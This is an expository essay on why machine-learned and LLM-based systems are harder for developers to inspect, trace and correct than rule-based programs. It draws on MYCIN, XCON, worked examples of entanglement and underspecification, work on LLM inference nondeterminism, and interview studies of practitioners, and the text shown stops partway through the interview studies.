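# Transparency, Traceability and Controllability in Machine Learning: The Problems for Developers and the Interface Techniques Proposed

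## What rule-based programs let developers see, trace and change

Transparency, traceability and controllability determine how well people can understand and repair the software they are responsible for. They matter most when a program does something its makers did not want. Its developers, the people who build or maintain it, then have to see what it computed, find where the fault entered, and change that behaviour without affecting the rest. For most of the history of computing this work was tedious but routine, because people had written the program's instructions and could read them. A machine-learned program gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the steps by which it gets from, say, an application form to a decision. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, have responded with displays, controls and debugging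 tools meant to give developers back some of what they lost. But older programs were harder to manage than their tidy rules suggest, so developers lost less than it might seem.

### Three properties that come apart

Transparency is how far a person can see what a system computes and why it produced an output. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, distinguish it from explainability. Explainability depends on a person's judgement ("Do I understand the decision?"), while transparency suggests something closer to a physical property, which an engineer might hope to measure. Standards bodies use the word more broadly. In ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary of AI terms, transparency means that appropriate information about a system is available to the people with a stake in it, according to extracts reproduced by Holistic AI,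 an AI-governance vendor. A good leaflet might be enough for a loan applicant, but a developer looking for a fault needs transparency in the narrower sense of seeing what the system computes and why.

Traceability is how far a person can follow an output or a fault back through records to its source, such as a data file, a line of code, a model version or a human decision. For Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, it requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, which takes more than a log of events. The older software-engineering definition, from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 as quoted in Azarang (2026), *From Traceability to Justifiability*, is the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical entities", for instance between a requirement, the component that meets it and the test that checks it. Kroll's account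 adds purpose, which the makers of a famous rule-based program failed to record.

Controllability is how far a person can detect a system's state and change its behaviour as intended, without unwanted side effects. Calero Valdez and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) for this pairing of detection and change. Norman models use as a loop in which a person forms a goal, acts, perceives the system's new state and compares it with the goal. The loop breaks if the person cannot act or cannot tell what the action did. ISO/IEC (2024) also describes controllability in terms of system states and the transitions between them.

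*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines "meaningful human control" as the unity of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. That definition may suit assigning blame after an accident, but it is too coarse for repair work, because a program can be transparent, traceable or controllable without being all three. A lender that buys a scoring formula from a credit bureau may be able to read every term but have no right to change any, which gives it transparency without control. A lender with a sealed scoring program and an adjustable cut-off has some control without transparency, because staff can raise approvals by moving the cut-off but cannot see how the program arrives at a score. A lender that archives the data files, the training code and the name of the manager who approved each model can trace a refusal to a particular model built on a particular day,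 even if the model's arithmetic is unreadable.

### A lender with five rules

A lender could decide loans with five written rules, with a model trained on its past loans, or with an agent, built on a large language model, that reads the application and the lender's policy. The rule-based program checks its rules in order and stops at the first one whose condition is true.

1. If the applicant is under 18, refuse.
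2. If monthly debt repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income, refuse.
3. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
4. If the applicant has held the current job for less than six months, pass the application to a loan officer.
5. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month and would owe €1,260 of it in repayments. The program refuses the loan because repayments would take 42% of income, which is above the 40% limit in rule 2, and the later rules never run. If the lender's written policy sets the limit at 45%, rule 2 is wrong. The version history of the rule file shows who entered 40 and when, and may also give the reason. The developer can fix only that fault by changing 40 to 45.

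The developer can also work out beforehand that the edit affects only applicants above 40% and up to 45%. These applicants now go on to rules 3, 4 and 5, so some will still be refused. A search through old applications will find every past applicant in this range. This is a best case for software, and the program is very small, yet traceability still depends on the lender keeping a version history. Without one, rule 2 is still readable, but nobody can find out whether 40 was a typo or a decision.

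### MYCIN and the questions WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections such as meningitis and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to give advice, and it made medical judgements using if-then rules that its makers drew from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if the organism's gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is coccus (round), then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true.

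The programmers wrote every rule from a library of 60 building blocks. They gave each block an English template with blanks, which the program filled in to print any rule in English. New rules made from the same blocks needed no new templates. The small vocabulary also let the program search the rules. To list every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it went through the rules that draw conclusions about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

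MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that drew conclusions about identity. If it could not yet check a condition in one of those rules, checking that condition became a new goal, which it pursued by trying other rules or asking the physician. It stored these steps in a "history tree". Each node held a goal and the methods the program had tried, along with every rule that failed and the clause at which it failed.

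The WHY and HOW commands let a physician move up and down this tree. In the sample consultation that Scott and colleagues print, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints Rule 037 and separates the conditions already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives .8 evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up a level to Rule 003, which uses that category to determine the organism's identity. The physician can move down the tree by using HOW to ask how the program established a fact. For the finding that the organism was facultative, the program prints Rule 027 and its certainty factors, .8 for facultative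 and .2 for anaerobic. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the physician had entered the result.

So every line of the reasoning ends at a numbered rule or at something a person typed, and the printed rules are the same ones the program ran. This is a stronger explanation than one that a second program produces afterwards. However, Scott and colleagues held that printing the rules is enough only if the information in them adequately shows why the program acted.

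William Clancey, one of that chapter's writers, came to doubt that it did. Clancey had tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students, and found that the explanations were of little use to a student. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) works through Rule 543. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule suggests three likely bacteria, with *E. coli* first at .4. The rule is easy to read, but the program does not contain the medical reason that connects steroids to those bacteria. An expert would use that reason to judge when to break the rule.

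The rules also had no place to record why questions came in a particular order. A rule's author could put "the infection is meningitis" ahead of "the infection is bacterial" for a good clinical reason, and that order steered the consultation. Elsewhere the order was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numeric order, so it might raise alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543. Some rules were there only to control when others would run. Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rule set difficult to modify. This is a judgement from experience with one program, without a count of failed edits, but the mechanism is convincing: a maintainer who doesn't know which features of a rule are deliberate cannot tell which are safe to change. Each MYCIN rule was transparent, and a user could trace any conclusion to its rules.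 But users could not trace the rules to their purpose, Kroll's third requirement, and this made the program harder to control.

This was not unique to MYCIN. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a large middle group of such programs, in which explicit knowledge from experts governs most of the behaviour, and notes that they mostly use canned problem-solving tactics instead of reasoning from first principles.

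### XCON and the cost of six thousand rules

The best record of what happens when rules multiply comes from the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers combine components freely, and some orders lacked essential parts or contained parts that would not work together. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, R1, to check and complete the orders and to lay out the components in their cabinets. DEC renamed it XCON. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and saved an estimated $25 million a year.

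The program was hard to maintain. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account from DEC, reports that it had about 750 rules when it was delivered in 1980. Most of the engineers who inherited it had never worked in AI, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain it alone, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. It later grew to 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gave the total as 6,200, with roughly half of the rules changing every year, which works out to about a dozen changes each working day. The paper reported that performance remained satisfactory but that the program was becoming more and more difficult to change.

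Many of these changes were unavoidable, because DEC kept releasing new products and the rules had to keep up. But the program's size also caused problems. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe it as a major difficulty that rule authors usually don't specify each rule's function, so a later reader can see what a rule does but not its purpose in the whole program. Clancey made the same complaint about a medical program. The 1991 paper also notes that when several rules match the same situation, the interpreter chooses among them using built-in heuristics that appear in none of the rules. Predicting what a new rule will do therefore requires knowing which rules it competes with. That meant reading five lines in the lender's program, but it is far harder with 6,200 rules.

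Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had grown too complex for one person, so the R1 project divided the rules into modules to let maintainers specialise. DEC also created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues instead stored product knowledge about telephone equipment as declarative descriptions, in a language that checks them for contradictions. They found that compilation exposed many inconsistencies before the program ran. Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as DEC's, so the comparison is fair, but the praise for the tool comes from the people who built the system.

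These accounts come from a few companies and mostly from insiders, so they don't show how rule-based software fares in general. They do show that legible rules alone are not enough. A DEC engineer with a wrong cabinet layout could in principle find the rule that produced it, read it and rewrite it, but the number of rules and their interactions made this laborious.

### Programs that people train instead of write

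Developers train a model instead of writing rules. A lender might gather records of 50,000 past loans, each with the applicant's details and whether the loan was repaid. A training program starts with a model whose numbers are arbitrary, feeds in some loans, compares the model's estimates with what happened, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each number w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how steeply the error rises as w rises, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

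The numbers are the model's weights, and together they determine its behaviour. A simple model may have one weight for each input, which a person can read almost like a rule. A deep network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and a single weight affects the decisions on many applicants. Suppose such a model refuses the applicant at 42%. The developer can see that it estimated a 71% chance of repayment against a cut-off of 75%, and can print every weight, but none of them is the debt limit. The error may come from a branch office that once recorded late payers as defaulters, but the weights don't show which loans shaped them. If the developer corrects the records and retrains the model, its weights change throughout, and some applicants with no connection to that branch may get a different answer.

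Prompts let developers write explicit instructions again, but these are less binding than rules. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on very large amounts of text that responds to instructions in ordinary language. Most developers who build on an LLM never work with its weights directly. They work through the prompt, the text that goes into the model, which includes their own standing instructions and whatever the user supplies. The lender might write, "Refuse if repayments exceed 45% of income." This resembles rule 2, but an interpreter executes rule 2, while the sentence in the prompt is one more input to the weights and influences the output without guaranteeing that the model follows it.

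An agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly and lets it choose actions such as running code or searching. The lender's agent opens the application, looks up the policy, queries a credit bureau and drafts a letter. The model also generates the reason given to a refused applicant, which may not be what determined the decision. The developer also has the run trace, the ordered record of prompts, replies, tool calls and results, which may show that the agent read last year's policy. But the problem may be elsewhere. Azarang lists what an AI system's behaviour depends on besides its source code: the model version, the instructions, the retrieval configuration, the tool definitions, the runtime configuration and the environment. Each can change while the code stays the same, though Azarang concedes that ordinary records of the code are enough if the developers keep all of them fixed. To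 try to correct only this refusal, the developer can reword the prompt, then run old applications through the agent again to see what else the new wording changed.

Calero Valdez and colleagues state in one sentence that data-driven machine learning presents developers with more challenges in transparency, traceability and controllability. Their position paper on the European Union's AI Act cites a 2018 survey of explainable AI for this claim and has no data of its own on developers. They add that the HCI community has been developing techniques to provide the three properties even in systems that use deep learning or LLMs, and that it needs to do more. One of their examples is the Shapley value, which measures how much an input contributes to an output by averaging its contribution over every order in which inputs could be added. A chart of Shapley values might show the lender that postcode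 weighs heavily in its refusals. Such a chart can be drawn in several ways, and they ask which of them helps a person detect an unfair decision and which merely persuades people that the system is fair. They also worry that sliders, which can give people many ways to adjust a generative model, can overburden them.

The claim is comparative, so XCON does not refute it. Written rules can be hard to maintain and learned weights harder still. A bigger problem is that the sentence is about developers, while the examples that follow it are about users. A loan officer deciding whether to trust one refusal may need quite different tools from an engineer looking for the bad records behind a hundred refusals.

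## Formal arguments: why learned behaviour is harder to read, trace and change

An engineer who wants to correct a hundred wrong refusals in a learned model faces obstacles that come from how training works. Simple algebra is enough to show most of them, without data from real companies. These obstacles reduce transparency, traceability and controllability to different degrees, and LLMs add others.

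### A specification made of examples

In the lender's rule file, somebody wrote the debt limit as an explicit line. When a team trains a model instead, it specifies the behaviour it wants only through the loan records and the measure of error. These define what should happen to the applicants in the records, and the weights that training produces determine how the model treats everyone else.

Developers often have no alternative to machine learning. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that teams need it exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. For example, nobody can write down rules that separate photographs of cats from those of dogs, so a developer has no specification to check a trained network against. Lending is a milder case, since a lender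 can write down at least part of its policy.

This mostly damages transparency. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) drew on seven commercial projects, including a property-valuation network that Swedish banks had used for over ten years, and regarded the loss as unavoidable. They argued that nobody would need a complex model for a problem simple enough for symbolic logic, and that an accurate explanation of a truly irreducible model must be as complex as the model. The second claim applies only to truly irreducible models and to explanations of the whole model. A developer fixing one refusal needs to explain only that refusal, and that explanation may be much shorter.

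### Changing anything changes everything

Entanglement means that changing one input, example or instruction also changes a model's other behaviour. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it can be demonstrated with only two inputs.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, x₁, and savings, x₂. Both are standardised (rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and their correlation is 0.8 because people with high incomes tend to have high savings. The true score is y = x₁ + x₂, so a linear model trained on both inputs learns a weight of 1 for each. The lender then stops collecting savings data and retrains on income alone. The best weight is now the covariance of x₁ and y divided by the variance of x₁. The variance is 1, and the covariance is 1 (income with itself) plus 0.8 (income with savings), so the weight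 on income rises from 1 to 1.8, although nothing about income has changed. If the lender used written rules instead, deleting one would leave the others unchanged.

The overall accuracy barely shows the problem. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the one-input model fails to explain only 0.36 of it, or 10%. But an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average and whose savings are one below should score 0, and the model gives 1.8. If the link between income and savings later disappears, the same model will fail to explain 82% of the variation. Sculley and colleagues warn that many learning methods credit two correlated inputs equally, or even pick the one that isn't the cause, which makes models brittle in this way.

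The word "everything" exaggerates. In the two-input model, the new weight is 1 plus the correlation, so with uncorrelated inputs it would have stayed at 1. Sculley and colleagues fairly answer that no inputs are ever really independent, but a correlation of 0.01 moves the weight only to 1.01, so how much entanglement matters depends on the data.

Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to learning settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, illustrate it with an engineer who changes an input's default value from 0 to −1 and shifts the entire system's behaviour. If an input has been slightly wrong for years, the model has probably adjusted to the error, so even correcting the input makes the predictions worse. Entanglement therefore mostly damages controllability.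 One remedy that Sculley and colleagues suggest is to monitor predictions group by group, which helps a developer notice the side effects but does not prevent them.

### Several concepts in one unit

A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. A network can spread one concept over many units, which makes it harder to read than if each unit stood for one thing. It can also store several concepts in the same unit, which is called superposition and lets it represent more concepts than it has units.

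A toy case has two units and three concepts that might come up in a loan application: farm income, student debt and a past bankruptcy. Training could give each concept a direction in the plane whose axes are the two units, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Farm income is then (1, 0), student debt (−0.5, 0.87) and bankruptcy (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the two products. If only farm income is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A network that treats negative readings as zero gets all three right. If farm income and student debt occur together, the reading for each of them is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom coincide.

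Suppose a developer wants the model to disregard farm income. The first unit responds to it most strongly, so the developer switches that unit off. The reading for farm income drops from 1 to 0, as intended, but the readings for student debt and bankruptcy also fall, from 1 to 0.75, so the edit unintentionally changes how the model treats people with student debt or a bankruptcy.

Superposition hides concepts without destroying them, because anyone who knew the three directions could still read the concepts. But training doesn't label the directions, and a real layer may have thousands of units. Arpteg and colleagues describe the same difficulty for software engineers, who normally divide a system into simple blocks. A deep network instead forms its own layers of abstraction, which are hard to predict and hard to separate afterwards. Superposition therefore makes a network less transparent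 at the level where a developer would naturally look, and harder to control.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Suppose income and savings were perfectly correlated in the lender's records. Weights of 1 and 1 would then fit as well as 2 and 0, or 0 and 2, and testing the models on similar applicants would not reveal a difference. But for an applicant with high income and low savings (1 and −1), the three models give scores of 0, 2 and −2.

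D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning records from the same source that the developers kept out of training. One example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Under the standard equations, the first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second less than 5%. In their simulations, such forecasts differed by orders of magnitude depending on the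 value of D at which the fitting started.

They found the same thing in real data. From UK Biobank records they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models differed only in which of several near-duplicate genetic variants they used. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance on non-British patients varied far more, and the correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The problem therefore occurs even in linear models, whose weights anyone can read.

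D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a deep image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the standard test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe particular behaviours, on groups of models with nearly equal scores like these. They found important differences between models in the same group in every field they tried, including medical imaging and language.

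Underspecification is a separate problem from misleading data. In one cited example of misleading data, a skin-cancer classifier had learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and any accurate model trained on those images would tend to learn the same shortcut. With underspecification, identical training processes learn different shortcuts. Routine retraining can therefore change how a lender's model treats unusual applicants while its test score stays the same, which makes the model harder to control. Its behaviour is also harder to trace, because the source may be only an arbitrary random seed.

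### Weights that depend on every record

After T training steps, a weight equals its starting value minus η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T), where η is the step size and each g is the slope of the error at that step. If the lender makes ten passes through 50,000 loans, one loan at a time, the sum has 500,000 terms. Each slope depends on the current weights, which depend on every loan processed before it. Removing one loan deletes its ten terms and changes nearly all the terms after the first one deleted.

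A developer therefore cannot attribute any part of a weight to the branch office that recorded late payers as defaulters. The developer can measure the branch's effect by retraining without its records and comparing the two models, but both must use the same random seed, because underspecification means that different seeds can produce different models from the same data. Repeating this for every suspicious record soon becomes impractical, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the effect, such as influence functions. Some learned programs avoid the problem. For example, a program that copies the outcome of the most similar past loan can show which loan it used.

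This makes learned behaviour harder to trace, and good records solve only part of the problem. Arpteg and colleagues write that reproducing a result may require a record of the hardware, platform, source code, configuration, training data and model state. With all of these, the lender can trace a refusal to a dataset and the people who assembled it, but that does not identify the faulty row.

### Prompts and sampling

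A developer who builds on an LLM faces all of these obstacles but can't reach them, because they are inside someone else's model. The developer's own instructions add another obstacle, because they can be ambiguous. "Refuse if repayments exceed 45% of income" doesn't specify whether income is before or after tax, or whether a partner's salary counts. A programmer who turns that sentence into a rule has to choose a variable, and anyone can look up the choice. When the sentence is used as a prompt, nobody makes this choice, and the model may in effect interpret "income" differently for different applicants. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a data agent that might select customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries are nearly identical as text but return different sets of customers.

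How much this matters depends on how well people write the instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks, found that agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. This variation was not significantly related to success, and the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The study did not test real external services, so agents may be less consistent in a live system.

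Even an unambiguous prompt can produce different results, because LLMs usually choose their words at random, weighted by probability. An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to exp(z/T), and draws one token. T is the temperature, and lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent's scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%.

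This makes repairs hard to verify. Suppose the escalation is a mistake and occurs in 20% of runs. A developer rewords the prompt and sees five clean runs in a row. Even if the new wording did nothing, that would happen about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. It takes 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. One run is enough to check an edit to a rule.

### Can an LLM's runs be made repeatable?

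The draw is easy to repeat because the random numbers come from a deterministic formula, so the same seed produces the same draws. At a temperature of 0 there is no draw, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Yet *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

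The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On the graphics processors (GPUs) that run LLMs, the order of addition depends on how many users' requests the server is handling in one batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the texts diverge from there. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests alone and then on a busy server, and found that hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference and almost none immediately after it.

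Researchers disagreed about part of this explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the variation to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines showed that a GPU repeating the same multiplication gives identical results every time, and traced the variation to changing batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit that account, since they varied the batch size along with the number and type of GPUs. Across 12 such set-ups, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9.15% with 16-bit arithmetic and 0 with 32-bit arithmetic.

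Thinking Machines then fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in SGLang, a widely used program for serving LLMs. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, output for all 11 fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back whenever the two versions disagree. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back.

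Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set a stricter standard. Any two runs with the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state must produce scores that agree to the last bit at every position both reach. They tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, while varying batch size, the splitting of long prompts and the reuse of stored results. Most configurations passed with one model, but with another, Gemma 3 4B, every configuration failed some comparisons of every kind. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is backed by a computer-checked proof, which assumes that the GPU compiler is correct. Vosti runs faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but slower than its ordinary ones.

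Developers who run a model themselves can therefore make inference repeatable, with some trade-offs, while those who rent one over the internet depend on the provider. Repeatable output can still be wrong or unpredictable, since a system that meets Qin and colleagues' definition may give the same wrong answer every time, and a different one if the user rewords the question.

### Long runs multiply small differences

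An agent feeds each output into its next step, so a difference in one step carries into later ones. If each step repeats exactly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a 20-step run is identical with probability 0.98²⁰, about 67%. For 100 steps it is 13%. Fixing the model's arithmetic and seed is not enough to guarantee identical runs because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a web page or database can still change between runs.

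The measured variation between runs depends on how tightly researchers control the test environment. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of LLM agents, used a simulated clock, seeded randomness and temperature 0, and 86.6% of model-and-task pairs showed no variation over three runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports running several agents ten times each with the same configuration. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and temperature 0 never reduced the variance. If a new prompt raises the success rate by three points in a single comparison, the improvement may be due to chance.

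Variation harms traceability less than it harms controllability. A complete run trace shows which policy document the lender's agent read, even if the run cannot be repeated. Replaying the recorded tool results, as Hydari and Iqbal suggest, also lets a developer test a new prompt under the conditions of the failed run.

### Kroll's objection

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that none of this makes software inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose, choose a tool and decide that it is good enough to use. They must have had reasons for doing so, and others can demand to see them. Kroll sees opacity as a choice by those who deploy the system and a product of their power over the people it affects. Outsiders can understand a system through its goals, requirements and design history, or through its inputs, outputs and results.

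The first way can rule out a model before anyone uses it. A lender's model might link good clothes to repayment, but reviewers should reject it, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The second way needs no access to the mechanism. Kroll's example is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll grants that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanistically, but calls the barrier illusory and considers it malpractice to deploy a system without adequate testing.

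The argument is strongest on repeatability. Kroll wrote that any system, even one that uses randomness, can be built to be fully reproducible, and that failing to do so is poor engineering. The work by Thinking Machines and Qin and colleagues largely supports this for the model's own computation. But when a method halves a server's output, operators have a better excuse for not using it than Kroll's word "malpractice" suggests. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, argue instead that businesses will always pay a "stochastic tax" for monitoring and correcting agents that vary, however well they design them. But they assume that minimum cost in their model and illustrate it with a simulation, so it is not evidence against Kroll. The better reply is that ambiguous instructions and changing surroundings remain even when the arithmetic repeats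 exactly.

Kroll also has a good answer to the problem of specification by example. A lender can write down what its model is for, which inputs the model must not use and which tests it must pass. This works less well for tasks that nobody can specify in words, because the tests are themselves more examples and cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Underspecification supports both sides of the argument. Stress tests are the kind of validation Kroll asks for, and a company that skips them has chosen not to know what they would show. But all 1,000 of the eye-pressure models would have passed ordinary validation on British patients, and stress tests work only if the tester already suspects which difference matters.

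The objection barely weakens the arguments from entanglement and superposition. Tests after each change can show the lender's developer which applicants' decisions changed, but the weight on income still goes to 1.8, and switching off one unit still disturbs three concepts. Kroll is mainly concerned with how society should govern software. A regulator who wants to know whether refusals are fair can ignore the units, but a developer who has to change one behaviour cannot. The argument that every weight depends on the whole training set still holds in a narrower form, because the developer can use design records to trace a refusal to the dataset but not to the single bad row.

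### What the arithmetic leaves out

None of these arguments can show how much trouble the mechanisms cause in practice. The correlation of 0.8 and the repeat probability of 0.98 are illustrative, and the same formulas give much milder results with a correlation of 0.1 and a repeat probability of 0.999. Sculley and colleagues had real systems in mind, but *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes their paper as a conceptual essay with a qualitative discussion of impact. D'Amour and colleagues showed experimentally that equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter, but they designed their tests to find such differences, so the results don't indicate how often companies have deployed the wrong model.

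The arguments also do not show whether learned systems take more work overall. XCON's rules were easy to read, but keeping them up to date still took a lot of work. A team that retrains a model once a month may spend less time on maintenance, even if nobody can explain exactly what the retraining changed.

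## Interviews and surveys: what developers report

Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed the people who build and maintain machine learning systems about the problems they face in practice. The earlier studies mostly concern models that companies trained themselves, such as those for credit scoring, and the later ones concern products built on LLMs.

### Explanations that engineers used and did not trust

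Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them data scientists, at 20 companies. Many had tried feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for an output the model has already produced, and felt uneasy about it. One data scientist in finance found LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. SHAP gave this person consistent results, but they were only estimates of Shapley values.

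Practitioners also struggled to trace faults in deployed systems. A lead data scientist at a software company described asking a colleague to check a model's parameters before installation and being told to reuse the old ones. When a problem appeared, it could come from the model or the software around it, and "Figuring out which side has the problem" was the "grueling part". A data engineer at a bank said a run over historical data to look for a cause could take days.

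*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not use explanation tools, and most of these struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. One asked how to divide the credit between correlated inputs, such as income and savings in the lender's model. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, interviewed these data scientists and asked whether explainability would help with their "pain points", which may have encouraged them to describe problems that such tools address. In organisations that already used explanations, engineers debugging the model read them far more often than the people affected by its decisions did.

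Mozilla's study *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed 7 more. Of the 19 who answered the survey question about trust, none fully trusted the explanations, 12 distrusted them and 7 were sceptical or unsure, even though the survey went to people who already worked on transparency and might be expected to favour explanation tools. Only 19 people finished the 48 questions, and they may have been those with the most complaints.

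### How teams check a product built on an LLM

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and a car's voice assistant. Only four participants were software engineers and three were data scientists. The others were researchers, designers and marketers. Participants mostly used models that other companies had trained, so they judged the whole product by its outputs. Van der Maden and colleagues coded the transcripts and sorted what participants did into ten practices.

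| Practice | Participants (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Hammering the system to see where it fails |
| Collecting user feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down; watching people think aloud |
| Working with domain experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | Accuracy scores; a second LLM as grader |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
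| Choosing metrics | 14 | One score that managers can follow |
| Building reusable test kits | 11 | An internal test platform |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | A meeting to settle what a term means |
| Documenting methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Making the case for a budget |

In a vibe check, someone tries the system and judges whether the output feels right. The designer of a creative-writing assistant did this systematically, running the same prompt for different characters, reading the lines aloud and scoring them out of ten in a spreadsheet. Formal feedback could be less informative. In legal research, for example, a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several errors an answer contains. During trials of the car's voice assistant, a user was delighted by behaviour that engineers considered a bug.

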